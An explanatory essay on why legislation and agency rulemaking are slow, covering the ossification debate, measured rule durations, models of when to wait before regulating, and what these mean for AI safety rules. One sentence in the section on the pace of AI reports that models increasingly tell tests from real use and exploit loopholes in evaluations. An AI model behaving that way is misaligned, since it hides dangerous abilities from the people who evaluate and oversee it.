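# Why lawmaking and regulation are slow, and what AI safety policy should take from them

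## How laws and rules are made, and how long they take

In lawmaking, a legislature turns a proposal into binding law. Most modern states add a second stage, regulation, in which government agencies fill in the details the legislature left open. Across both stages, a proposal may go through drafting, public comment, economic review, votes in two chambers and years of litigation, and at each step someone can change, slow or stop it. Some of these steps exist to catch mistakes or to keep a single interest from writing the rules. Others accumulated by accident, and a few survive mainly because someone profits from the delay.

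These procedures matter for AI safety policy, the laws and rules that governments adopt to limit harm from advanced AI systems. Writers on technology law use the term *pacing problem* for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. AI changes within months. The size of the gap also depends on how long laws and rules take to make, and scholars disagree about that.

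### From a bill to a statute

A federal law in the United States begins as a bill, which any member of the House of Representatives or the Senate may introduce. The chamber refers it to a committee responsible for the subject. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full chamber. It may also do nothing, which is how most bills fail. In the House, the Rules Committee usually sets the terms of debate. In the Senate, a minority can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The two chambers must pass identical text, so where their versions differ, members negotiate a compromise and both chambers vote again. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. A bill still unfinished when a two-year Congress ends has to start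 again.

Political scientists call each of these stages a veto point because a person or body can stop a proposal there. The process has no standard duration. Congress can complete it in days when the leaders of both parties want it to, but it can also go decades without acting on a subject.

After the president signs a bill, a second process often begins, because Congress tends to set a goal in the statute and order an agency to work out the requirements. Agencies issue far more rules than Congress passes laws. *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O'Connell, 2008) reports that in 2001 Congress passed 136 public laws, 24 of them major, while federal agencies issued 3,453 rules.

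### From a draft rule to the last appeal

Rulemaking starts inside the agency, where staff gather data, choose an approach and write a draft. The agency lists the project in the Unified Agenda, a public list of rules in preparation, published twice a year. Before committing itself, the agency may also publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which describes the problem and asks the public for views and information. The agency's lawyers also check the draft, which can take longer than any step the public sees. Yackee and Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), interviewed eleven regulators at the Interior Department, which manages federal land and wildlife. Some rule writers saw the department's legal office as a "black hole" where a proposal could vanish for months or years because its lawyers put their court cases first.

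*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the main laws and orders that require further analysis before a rule is published. Under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, an agency must examine how its rule would affect small businesses and other small entities. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, it needs White House approval before requiring the public to fill in new forms. Executive Order 12866 directs it to assess costs and benefits and to send significant drafts to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews major agency rules before publication.

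The next stage, notice-and-comment rulemaking, is public and dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes the proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and issues a final rule with an explanation. Lubbers (2010) calls this the procedural minimum for most significant rules; an agency may add oral hearings. Asimow points out in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits* that the Act requires only a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts have since come to expect a much fuller explanation.

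After a second review at OIRA, the final rule appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and usually takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 for a major rule. Congress can still cancel it by passing a resolution, if the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. It first did so in 2001, when it struck down a workplace ergonomics rule from the last months of the Clinton administration. Opponents can also ask the agency to reconsider, or sue. A court may uphold the rule, strike it down or send it back for more work, and the losing side may appeal. Opponents usually sue over important rules. Johnson (2008), in *Ossification's Demise*, found that they had challenged 75 percent of the economically significant rules the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 2001 and 2005, roughly those with a yearly effect on the economy of at least $100 million.

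The European Union's executive, the European Commission, has a near-monopoly on proposing legislation and normally publishes an assessment of likely effects with each major proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, each settle their own position. Negotiators from the three institutions then meet, mostly in private, to agree on one text, which Parliament and Council must both adopt. On most subjects the Council decides by a qualified majority, which requires at least 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An EU regulation then binds directly, while a directive leaves each country to write its own law. Much of the detail comes later, in technical standards and in delegated acts, which let the Commission update parts of a law without repeating the full legislative procedure. The EU's AI Act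 was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties due to start later.

### Measured durations

Nobody keeps a full record of how long American rules take to make. When GAO asked four agencies how much time and staff their rules required, the agencies could supply little systematic data. Outside researchers have built their own measures, and their results depend heavily on when they start counting.

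Some studies of how long rules take count from the published proposal, while others start earlier. Yackee and Yackee, a lawyer and a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin, counted from the proposal. They traced every notice-and-comment rule that the Interior Department proposed from 1950 to 1990, 2,718 final rules in all. O'Connell also counted from the proposal, using the Unified Agenda from 1983 to 2003 to calculate averages for ten large agencies. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, also uses the Unified Agenda but counts from a rule's first listing there. GAO reconstructed sixteen case histories from the start of work. In a later report, *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), it did something similar for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety standards.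 Medical Xpress (2014) described a study of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) most important rules that also included the time before the proposal.

| Source | Rules covered | Counted from | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department, proposals of 1976–1990 | Proposal | About 65% within one year, 90% within about two |
| O'Connell | Ten agencies, 1983–2003 | Proposal | Averages from 244 days (Commerce) to 761 days (Health and Human Services) |
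| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules, 1996–2016 | First listing in the Unified Agenda | Average 2.4 years; 4.4 years with an advance notice |
| GAO | 16 major or significant rules issued 2006–2008 | Start of work | Average about 4 years; range about 1 to 14 |
| GAO | OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | Start of work | Average over 7 years; range 15 months to 19 years |
| Medical Xpress | Most important FDA rules, 2000–2012 | Pre-rule phase | Median 7.3 years |

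The figure of four to five years often cited in debates about regulation comes from the Public Citizen data and applies only to economically significant rules with an advance notice. The average for these rules rose to 4.7 years when the agency also had to analyse effects on small businesses. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, a commentary on an environmental law blog, cautions that the advance notice may not cause the delay, since agencies may issue such notices when a rule is unusually complicated or contentious.

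Public Citizen also reported that rules were taking longer, with economically significant rules averaging 3.4 years if completed in 2015 and 3.8 years if completed in the first half of 2016. But O'Connell found that agencies finish more rules in the last months of a presidency than in the same months of other years, so the average for a president's final year may be raised by an unusual number of old projects. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of much regulation, accused Public Citizen of excluding data and drawing arbitrary timelines in a related report on such last-minute rules.

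The longest delays harm people. In 2003 dust explosions killed workers at several American plants, and the federal board that investigates chemical accidents later recommended that OSHA write a rule on combustible dust. Two years after the recommendation, sugar dust exploded at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 people. Three years after that, iron dust killed five more workers. According to testimony before the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, the rule was still pending nearly six years after the board's recommendation.

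### The dispute over ossification

Administrative lawyers usually explain such cases as ossification, the claim that added procedure has made rulemaking so slow and costly that agencies avoid making or updating rules. The law professor Thomas McGarity gave the thesis its best-known statement in 1992. He dated the change to the second half of the 1970s, by which time the courts, the White House and Congress had all tightened their supervision of agencies. For two decades most specialists treated the thesis as settled, largely because of case studies.

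Yackee and Yackee tested whether procedure had obstructed rulemaking at the Interior Department. If it had, they reasoned, then from 1976 onwards the department should have issued fewer rules, abandoned more of its proposals and taken longer over the rest. Only the third happened. Final rules rose from an average of about 62 a year in 1955–1975 to about 94 in 1976–1990, and the share of proposals that became final hardly changed, from 89 to 88 percent. But the share of rules finished within 200 days of proposal fell from some 80 percent before 1976 to only about 40 percent afterwards.

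That is not necessarily too slow. McGarity described one to two years as normal for the first general rules of the Federal Trade Commission in the 1960s, and most of Interior's later rules met that standard. Only 17 rules in the dataset, fewer than one in a hundred, took five years or more. Some of the extra time also went into answering the public. The average final rule of the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because it included these answers. In a typical rule from 1959, the service addressed all comments in one sentence, stating that it had considered the relevant matters. In 1986, when it restricted signs and structures in the park opposite the White House, it printed nearly 6,000 words summarising the comments and replying to them.

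An earlier study by the same pair went further. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee 2010) used data from all active federal rule-writing agencies between 1983 and 2006 and concluded that procedural constraints may even speed rules up. The sample contained 14,495 rules, according to Cary Coglianese's review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss new work. White House review was associated with faster completion for the great majority of rules, those finished within 21 months, and with extra delay only for the minority that took longer. The suggested reason is that agencies pay more attention to rules they must defend at the White House. Another explanation fits the data equally well. An agency that expects a hard review has good reason to do the work before it publishes a proposal, which would shorten the measured interval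 but lengthen the project as a whole.

Pierce (2012) made a similar point central to his reply, *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. Pierce, a professor of administrative law and a long-standing believer in the thesis, argued that the Yackees had tested a claim nobody meant to make. He said that uncontroversial rules have always gone through quickly, and that ossification affects rules that are both high-stakes and controversial. He equated these roughly with the hundred or so economically significant rules issued each year. GAO counts more than 2,000 final regulations a year on average, so a severe problem confined to that hundred would barely affect the overall average.

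Pierce's other main objection is that counting from the proposal leaves out the years of work before it. A study of ninety EPA rules on toxic air pollution, by Wendy Wagner and two co-authors, found an average of four years of work before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Applying that ratio to the Interior Department, Pierce inferred that most of its rules had taken six to eight years. That estimate is too high, because it assumes two years between proposal and completion. Most Interior rules took less than one, which at the same ratio gives a total of under four years. There is also little reason to think that a hunting rule for a wildlife refuge needs as much preparation as a toxic-emissions standard. Still, studies that start with the proposal may miss most of the work.

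Pierce proposed using the deadlines Congress sets to judge whether agencies are too slow. A 1985 study found that the EPA had met only 17 percent of 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act. Part of the fault may lie with Congress, which sometimes sets dates that no agency could meet.

Studies disagree on whether the most important rules take longer to make. Johnson found that the EPA generally finished its 2001–2005 rules within one and a half to two years, and that those under the strictest requirements took little longer than the rest. The Yackees' 2010 study also found no extra delay for economically significant rules. But Public Citizen, counting from an earlier date, found that economically significant rules took 41 percent longer than average, and O'Connell and Jacob Gersen also found that significant rules take longer. Pierce concedes that nobody has measured a large enough sample of high-stakes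 rules, from first draft to finish, to settle the question.

The most serious gap in datasets of this kind is that they cannot include rules that agencies never attempted. Avoidance is half of what ossification means, and it can push the averages in the wrong direction. Johnson noted that if the EPA had been dropping its most contentious projects, its remaining rules would have looked faster. O'Connell, who judged the administrative state "not greatly ossified", added that no one knows how many rules agencies would write under lighter scrutiny, or how many would be desirable. Total output does not settle the question either, because demand for rules may have grown faster than output, and some of the added pages may come from heavier procedure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an argument based on output in 2008, which held that procedure cannot have hindered regulators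 much because the code of federal regulations had grown about fivefold since 1946. McGarity told the Yackees over dinner that ossification had always meant that rulemaking was worse than it ought to be, whatever it had been in the past. They took this to mean that the thesis may be impossible to test.

Uncertainty about how long rules take matters less for planning than it may seem. An ordinary rule takes one to two years from proposal to publication. An important, contested rule can easily take four or more years from the first draft, not counting any lawsuit. Rules that bind the companies building the most powerful AI systems would almost certainly be in the second group.

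### Where the delay comes from

Some of the time spent making laws and rules goes into steps that lawmakers designed as checks, so slowness alone is not a reason to reject a procedure. Two chambers must agree so that a narrow or temporary majority cannot legislate alone. Agencies must hear comments because their staff do not know everything about the industries they regulate. Courts review rules because agencies sometimes exceed their powers. It is still fair to ask whether these checks work and what drawbacks they have.

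Successive Congresses and presidents have added other requirements to rulemaking. GAO found that agency officials were less troubled by the recent additions than by two old ones, the Paperwork Reduction Act and the Regulatory Flexibility Act. Interior Department regulators told the Yackees that one of the department's agencies employed a person full-time to manage submissions under the paperwork law, although the White House almost never refused approval. They also said that another law required staff to deliver copies of new rules to Capitol Hill by hand. It seems unlikely that anyone would lose much if such requirements were dropped.

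Some delay is deliberate. A company that faces an expensive rule saves money for every month the rule is late, and it can seek delay by suing, demanding more study or turning to a friendly legislator. Republicans wrote several bills that would have added steps to rulemaking, and in 2016 Public Citizen accused them of wanting the delay. Officials also delay rules, whether to get past an election or because other work comes first. In 1959 the FDA began to consider what share of peanut butter must be peanuts. Its formal hearing produced a transcript of nearly 8,000 pages, and the matter ended only in 1970, after an appeal. The procedure was cumbersome, but the agency's staff had also thought the question unimportant and set it aside.

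Chosen delay is easy to confuse with *regulatory capture*, in which rules or enforcement serve the regulated industry instead of the public because of the industry's influence. A captured agency may delay a rule for years, but it may also rush out a rule that suits the largest firms and burdens their smaller rivals, so speed does not prove that an agency is independent. A company can also win years of delay in court against an agency it has not captured.

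The causes of delay overlap. A comment period is a deliberate check, but later requirements can make it more burdensome, and a well-funded opponent can use it to stall. Legal Planet sorts the possible causes into technical difficulty, procedure and politics, but finds no hard evidence of how much each contributes, because most of the work happens out of public view. Its author could estimate only the share taken up by OIRA's formal review, which was about 6 percent of the total time for economically significant rules.

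### The pace of AI

AI changes on a much shorter timescale than these. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, noted that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If an agency had proposed a rule on AI agents in February 2025 and taken 622 days to finish it, the EPA's average in O'Connell's data, the rule would have come out in the autumn of 2026. The systems it covered would by then have been very different from those its drafters had studied.

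A broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows the same pattern. The research organisation Epoch AI builds it by combining many tests of AI systems into one scale. In a data insight of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI (November 2026), in "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026", then reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. If the best score kept rising by 14 points a year, it would rise about 34 points, nearly seven times the gap between the last two records, in the 2.4 years that an average economically significant rule takes. It would rise more than 60 points in the 4.4 years that a rule with an advance notice takes. The index does not measure danger, and the trend may speed up or slow down.

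Some rules age more slowly. A duty to report serious accidents makes sense whatever the systems can do. A rule that prescribes a particular safety test is much more likely to become outdated, and the tests themselves have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues observe that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A regulator who had written the standard tests of 2024 into law would now be enforcing a weaker safeguard than intended.

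Slow lawmaking does not by itself mean that governments should move faster. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

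## When it pays to wait before making a rule

Finance theorists have long studied a simpler version of the evidence dilemma. A company considering a new factory can build now or wait until it knows more about demand. Waiting means losing the profits of the early years, but building too soon may leave the company with a factory that nobody needs and no way to get its money back. Waiting for more facts before making a costly, hard-to-reverse decision can therefore be valuable, even when the project looks profitable today. Economists call this the value of waiting.

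### A law as an investment

In 2004 Parisi, Fon and Ghei applied the same reasoning to lawmaking. In their model, a legislature incurs a cost now for benefits that arrive over the years, and it cannot fully recover that cost if the law proves useless. It does not know how large the benefits will be, because the law may not work or changing circumstances may make it obsolete, but it can choose when to pass the law. The usual test of a bill, whether its expected benefits exceed its costs, leaves out this choice of timing. Passing a law today gives up the chance to pass a better-informed one next year, and that loss is one of the law's costs.

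Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* sums up the model in four conditions. Delay makes more sense when more of the lawmaking cost is unrecoverable, when the legal environment becomes more certain with time, when the value of having the rule grows faster, and when the rule's immediate benefits are smaller. A rule against a danger that is already hurting people fails the last condition, even if it is uncertain whether it meets the others.

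In the basic model, knowledge arrives on its own while the legislature waits. Parisi, Fon and Ghei also considered the case in which the legislature learns from a law already in force. For example, without a duty to report serious accidents, companies may keep them secret, and the government could wait ten years without learning anything. Another extension lets politicians' time preferences influence when a law passes, since politicians may care a great deal about the next election.

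Rinehart (2025) wrote *The Value of Waiting* for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He argued that regulators hold what finance calls a real option, the right but not the duty to act later, and that a premature AI bill gives it up. AI would still be subject to law in the meantime, as he counted more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to it, in addition to existing powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

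But waiting might allow harm to occur, and Rinehart did not estimate how much. Whether he is right about a particular bill depends largely on that amount. He also wrote that for existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival, detection matters more than prevention. That supports making some rules early, because a government will struggle to detect these risks if nobody has to disclose them.

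### A worked case

The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose that a danger from some AI system is real with probability *p*, and that a rule removing the danger costs *K* to adopt. Lawmakers can adopt the rule now or wait a year, when they will know whether the danger is real. If they wait and it is real, it does harm *h* during that year.

Acting now costs *K* whatever the truth turns out to be. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is imaginary. If the danger is real, waiting costs *h* and then *K* as well, since lawmakers still have to adopt the rule. The expected cost of waiting is therefore *p* × (*h* + *K*), and acting now is the cheaper choice when

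*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *K*

The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the money we should expect to waste on an unnecessary rule. With *p* = 0.5 and *K* = 10, they are equal at *h* = 10, so waiting is better at *h* = 8 and acting is better at *h* = 20.

This assumes that a mistaken rule wastes all of *K*. If repeal recovers a share *r*, then *K* on the right becomes (1 − *r*) × *K*. At *h* = 8, acting is the better choice if repeal recovers more than a fifth of *K*. The value of *r* differs a good deal between laws. A company can stop filing reports on the day a reporting rule lapses, but it cannot easily revive a product it abandoned three years earlier. Legislators can raise *r*, for instance with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it.

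The formula assumes, too, that a year of waiting settles the question. Suppose instead that it does so only with probability *q*, and that lawmakers who are still in doubt at the end would adopt the rule anyway. The right side then shrinks to *q* × (1 − *p*) × *K*. At *h* = 8, waiting is now better only if it has more than an 80 percent chance of revealing the truth. If it teaches nothing at all, any expected harm is a reason to act at once. (Where lawmakers would never adopt the rule while in doubt, waiting without learning is simply a decision not to regulate.)

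| Illustration, with *p* = 0.5 and *K* = 10 | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 8 | 10 | 9 | Wait |
| *h* = 20 | 10 | 15 | Act |
| *h* = 8, repeal recovers half of *K* | 7.5 | 9 | Act |
| *h* = 8, waiting has an even chance of revealing the truth | 10 | 11.5 | Act |

For an unlikely catastrophe, with *p* = 0.01, acting now is better than waiting only if the harm during the wait is more than 99 times the cost of the rule. Two people who accept this reasoning could still disagree about AI if one puts the probability of disaster at one in ten and the other at one in a thousand.

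A government that waits for evidence still has to make the rule once the evidence arrives, and slow procedure delays it further. The harm entered in the formula should therefore include the harm done during that further delay, when AI systems will probably be more capable and more people will depend on them. But an agency can start work on a rule without committing to issue it. Drafting the rule while studying the danger incurs a small part of *K* and saves time if the danger proves real.

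Fagan and Khan identify another drawback of delay. In their own model, a crisis becomes likelier over time, and citizens can take precautions that make the coming rule more effective. The later they expect the rule, the fewer precautions they take. For example, people who expect a sea wall soon will repair their houses and stay in the area it will protect, but they have little reason to if they expect the wall only after the flood. The best date for the rule is therefore earlier than it would be if citizens' precautions did not depend on its timing. But the model assumes that citizens and lawmakers want the same thing, which is an optimistic assumption about companies that profit from the risk.

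### Other benefits of delay

Some scholars defend delay for reasons other than learning about a danger. Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argued that constitutional and legislative restrictions on when lawmakers may act reduce agency problems, which arise when someone who acts on behalf of others pursues private ends. A law's timing affects who receives its benefits and who bears its burdens, so a legislator might arrange for the benefits to arrive before an election and the burdens after it. A compulsory pause gives opponents time to notice. Gersen and Posner also saw timing rules as a remedy for poor deliberation, which might include a vote in the first days after a disaster. The same pause would also delay a sound law in a real emergency.

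*Optimal Ossification* (Nielson, 2018) went further and argued that delay can help regulators themselves. Agencies often need private companies to invest. If a company must build a $10 million plant to earn a regulatory incentive worth $1 million a year, it will build only if it trusts the incentive to last at least a decade. If the next administration could cancel the incentive overnight, the agency would have to offer far more to get the plant built. The agency's promise is more believable when changing a rule requires repeating the whole rulemaking procedure. Nielson's example was an Obama-era rule on methane emissions. The EPA under President Trump tried to suspend the rule while reconsidering it, but a federal appeals court held the suspension unlawful, so the agency would have to complete a new rulemaking to remove it.

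Nielson's other argument is that delay can help the public accept a rule. Most people do not follow what agencies do, and many distrust them. Delay gives newspapers, clubs and political parties time to explain a proposal, and gives the people affected time to object or prepare. He thought this mattered most for important and contentious rules, which are the ones ossification is said to slow down.

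He set limits to both arguments. If a commitment is too firm, an agency cannot correct an incentive that turns out to encourage something useless. The public will never be fully informed, and an agency that waited for that would lose credibility by accomplishing nothing. He conceded that legitimacy may be too vague to measure well. Above all, he wrote that rules aimed at an immediate danger gain least from credible commitment, because the agency "just wants some activity to stop."

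The benefit in Nielson's commitment argument comes from a rule being hard to change once it exists, and a slow start adds nothing to it. This benefit also conflicts with the advantage of reversible rules. If a company can rely on a promise for ten years, the promise must be hard to withdraw, which means a low *r* and a stronger case for waiting before making it. A developer deciding whether to build an expensive secure facility for its models might well value such a promise, but there is no benefit in making an order to withdraw a dangerous model hard to change.

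### The case against haste

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, an essay in the law and national security outlet Lawfare, legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argued that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly on AI than by waiting too long. The difficulty of correcting bad laws is central to their argument. Lawmakers who regulate a new technology early know little about it, so they get the details wrong. The mistakes then persist because businesses organise themselves around the statute and compliance professionals acquire an interest in keeping it.

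One of Dickinson and Frazier's examples was the computing threshold. California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act tied some duties to the amount of computing power a developer uses to train a model, aiming to cover only the largest models. Dickinson and Frazier objected that ordinary models would soon cross any such threshold, and that computing power may be a poor measure of danger. They also warned that mistakes made in one large market spread to others. A California rule on the flammability of furniture fabric became in effect a national standard, and manufacturers across the country used flame-retardant chemicals whose harm to health became clear only later. They worried about enforcement too, because a law that requires audits no official is competent to judge produces paperwork and a false sense of oversight.

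Dickinson and Frazier preferred to rely on the common law, which judges develop case by case. Courts already know how to ask whether a manufacturer sold a defective product or a user was careless, and they can ask the same about an AI system without first defining AI. Lawsuits also bring out facts that no drafter could have foreseen. Dickinson and Frazier answered the objection that courts are slow by arguing that slowness can be a virtue if the alternative is to lock in mistakes. Where legislation is unavoidable, they wanted it to be narrow and temporary, though they doubted that American politicians would have the patience to write it that way.

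Their criticism of computing thresholds is persuasive, and it applies to any fixed number in a statute about a fast-moving technology. Their broader claim that haste is the more common error is much weaker. They offered examples of laws that aged badly but did not count errors in either direction. There are also examples of waiting too long, such as the workers who died in dust explosions while OSHA had no combustible dust rule.

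Liability can also reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo found that patenting on implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability (cited in Gans 2024). Companies may find it harder to plan for an uncertain verdict than for a clear rule.

A more basic difficulty is that courts usually learn from injuries. Someone has to suffer harm, trace it to a cause and find a defendant who can pay. This works tolerably well when a chatbot defames a person, but not when a disaster kills thousands of people or costs more than the company responsible is worth, because by then a court can neither repair the damage nor collect the money. Dickinson and Frazier partly conceded this by allowing targeted, temporary statutes on top of the common law where truly novel, systemic risks emerge. That leaves a much smaller disagreement with people who want early safety rules, over whether a government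 can safely wait for such a risk to emerge before it legislates.

### Technology that is hard to withdraw

Dickinson and Frazier worry that laws become hard to change, but technologies do too. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

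*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models when a regulator should block an activity in advance and when it should allow it, watch what happens and, if necessary, order the company to undo it at some cost. The regulator should block the activity in advance only if it would be harmful on average and the cost of undoing it is above a certain threshold. Below that threshold, the regulator should allow even an activity that is harmful on average, because trying it shows whether it is actually harmful. More uncertainty raises the threshold, since there is more to learn. But when undoing the activity is expensive, the regulator may regret allowing it and still have to let it continue, because reversing it would cost more than the harm still to come.

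Companies can also deliberately make reversal more expensive. American and European authorities approved Facebook's purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The European Commission thought combining the two services would be technically difficult, partly because it believed that Facebook could not easily match their users' accounts. That belief was wrong, and the Commission fined Facebook for supplying inaccurate information. Facebook later began to integrate the platforms, which made a break-up costlier. Ottaviani and Wickelgren concluded that companies' power to manipulate these costs weakens the case for regulating afterwards. They also found that the threat of later reversal may discourage companies from starting projects that would have benefited everyone.

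Some AI decisions cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall every copy. Legislators can still repeal a law on the subject, however badly drafted. In such cases, an argument for waiting is mistaken if it treats the law, rather than the technology, as the irreversible step.

### Models of AI regulation

Economists who model AI regulation have mostly studied the irreversibility of the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new, faster-growing one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become. A sector should switch only when

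immediate gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if stuck

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, *λ* is the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ* a little. In their numerical example, *μ* starts at 20 percent, and if the technology is of the disastrous kind, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* is still about 8 percent.

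The best policy in this model is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. In the example, the old technology grows at 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. A better technology warrants more caution because it would do more damage in a disaster, and because its faster growth makes a short delay matter less in the long run. Private companies adopt the new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may help to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

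The estimates of 40 and 60 years are not reliable enough to plan around. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the inputs, and they assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed that assumption and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If regulators discover harms only by seeing AI in use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals them sooner. Both kinds of learning probably occur. Some faults appear only when millions of people use a system, while safety researchers can make progress on others without wider release. Gans's argument is also much weaker for harms that a company cannot correct.

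Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two. In their model, a company can scale up a technology but never scale it back. The company learns both by scaling and by letting time pass, may know more than the regulator, and may care too little about harm to others. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best result she can guarantee, whatever the company privately knows or prefers. The limit caps how far the company may scale by each date, and the regulator adjusts it as information comes in. She sets the cap at the level she would choose if she ran the technology herself. If the company goes slower, it does so because it sees value in keeping its options open, and society shares the benefit.

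They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. The result still holds if slower scaling also gives researchers and governments time to build safeguards.

This is probably the best theoretical argument for an early AI rule, but it depends on a regulator who can observe how far each company has scaled and change the cap as soon as she learns something, without being slowed by a comment period or lawsuit. A real agency that needed two years to revise the cap would be enforcing a limit based on old information, and a legislature that wrote one fixed number into a statute would have no adaptive limit.

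### Four questions for any procedure

Comment periods, White House reviews and lawsuits can all delay a rule, so they deserve the same scrutiny as a decision to wait. Four questions help to judge whether each is worth the time it takes.

1. **What error or abuse does it catch?** Delay that neither improves a rule nor restrains anyone has a cost and no benefit, except where investors or the public need the time.
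2. **Must it come before action, or can it run alongside or after?** A check that can correct a rule already in force need not leave people exposed in the meantime.
3. **Can a mistake be undone?** This applies to a mistaken rule and equally to a mistaken decision to let a technology spread. The harder of the two to reverse deserves more of the caution.
4. **Who gains while it runs?** McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that delay is in the regulatory process on purpose, partly because legislators wanted it there, according to The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020). Companies that save money while a rule is late are therefore not the only ones who may gain.

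## Public notice and comment

Notice-and-comment rulemaking gives people outside government their main legal chance to change a federal rule before it binds them. The Administrative Procedure Act requires little of the agency. The notice must cite the agency's legal authority and give either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the subjects and issues involved. The Act sets no minimum length for the comment period, which usually lasts 30 to 60 days, and it lets agencies skip notice and comment in some emergencies. An agency that did only what the Act requires could finish in a few months.

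Courts made the procedure much more demanding in the 1960s and 1970s. *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019) traces the change to liberal lawyers who no longer trusted agencies to act as neutral experts and feared that industry had captured them. Conservatives feared instead that officials would be too hostile to business, and they supported many of the same restrictions. Both groups encouraged judges to read new duties into the Act's brief text.

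### What the courts added

The first new duty was to disclose data. Since a 1973 case about emissions from cement plants, an agency has had to publish the studies and formulas it relies on. As Nielson points out, people can't say much of use about a rule if they haven't seen the evidence for it. Disclosure lets outsiders catch a wrong number or a bad assumption while the agency can still fix it. But the agency has to assemble its evidence before it proposes anything, and it may have to reopen the comment period if an important study arrives late. This duty is awkward for AI because much of the best evidence about a frontier model is the developer's confidential test results, and some of those results describe dangerous abilities and shouldn't be published. An agency would have to release summaries or base its rule on weaker public evidence.

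Courts also require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that an attentive reader could have anticipated it. This stops an agency from proposing one thing and imposing another, but it can also put a rule at legal risk when the agency changes it in response to comments. In 2015 the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers issued a rule on which waters the Clean Water Act protects. The final version contained distance limits that the proposal had lacked, and a group of states sued over the omission, though many of them had asked for distance limits in their comments. A federal appeals court nevertheless called the process "facially suspect" and blocked the rule across the country.

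An agency can avoid that outcome by settling most of the rule before it publishes a proposal, but then the serious bargaining happens before the public has a right to take part. The duty has a further drawback for AI because the facts may change between the proposal and the final rule. Suppose an agency proposes safety tests for single models and learns six months later that the worst failures come from teams of agents working together. If it adds a test for teams, it may have to start again. It can reduce this risk by asking for comments on several alternatives in the original proposal.

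Lastly, the agency must respond to every significant comment. This catches officials who collect objections and then ignore them. It also creates most of the work, since nobody knows which comments a court will later consider significant. Bagley observed that cautious agencies therefore answer nearly every substantive comment, often at great length, and that the law does not limit how much material a commenter may send. The National Park Service's increasingly long replies are a mild example.

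### Who comments, and who gets changes

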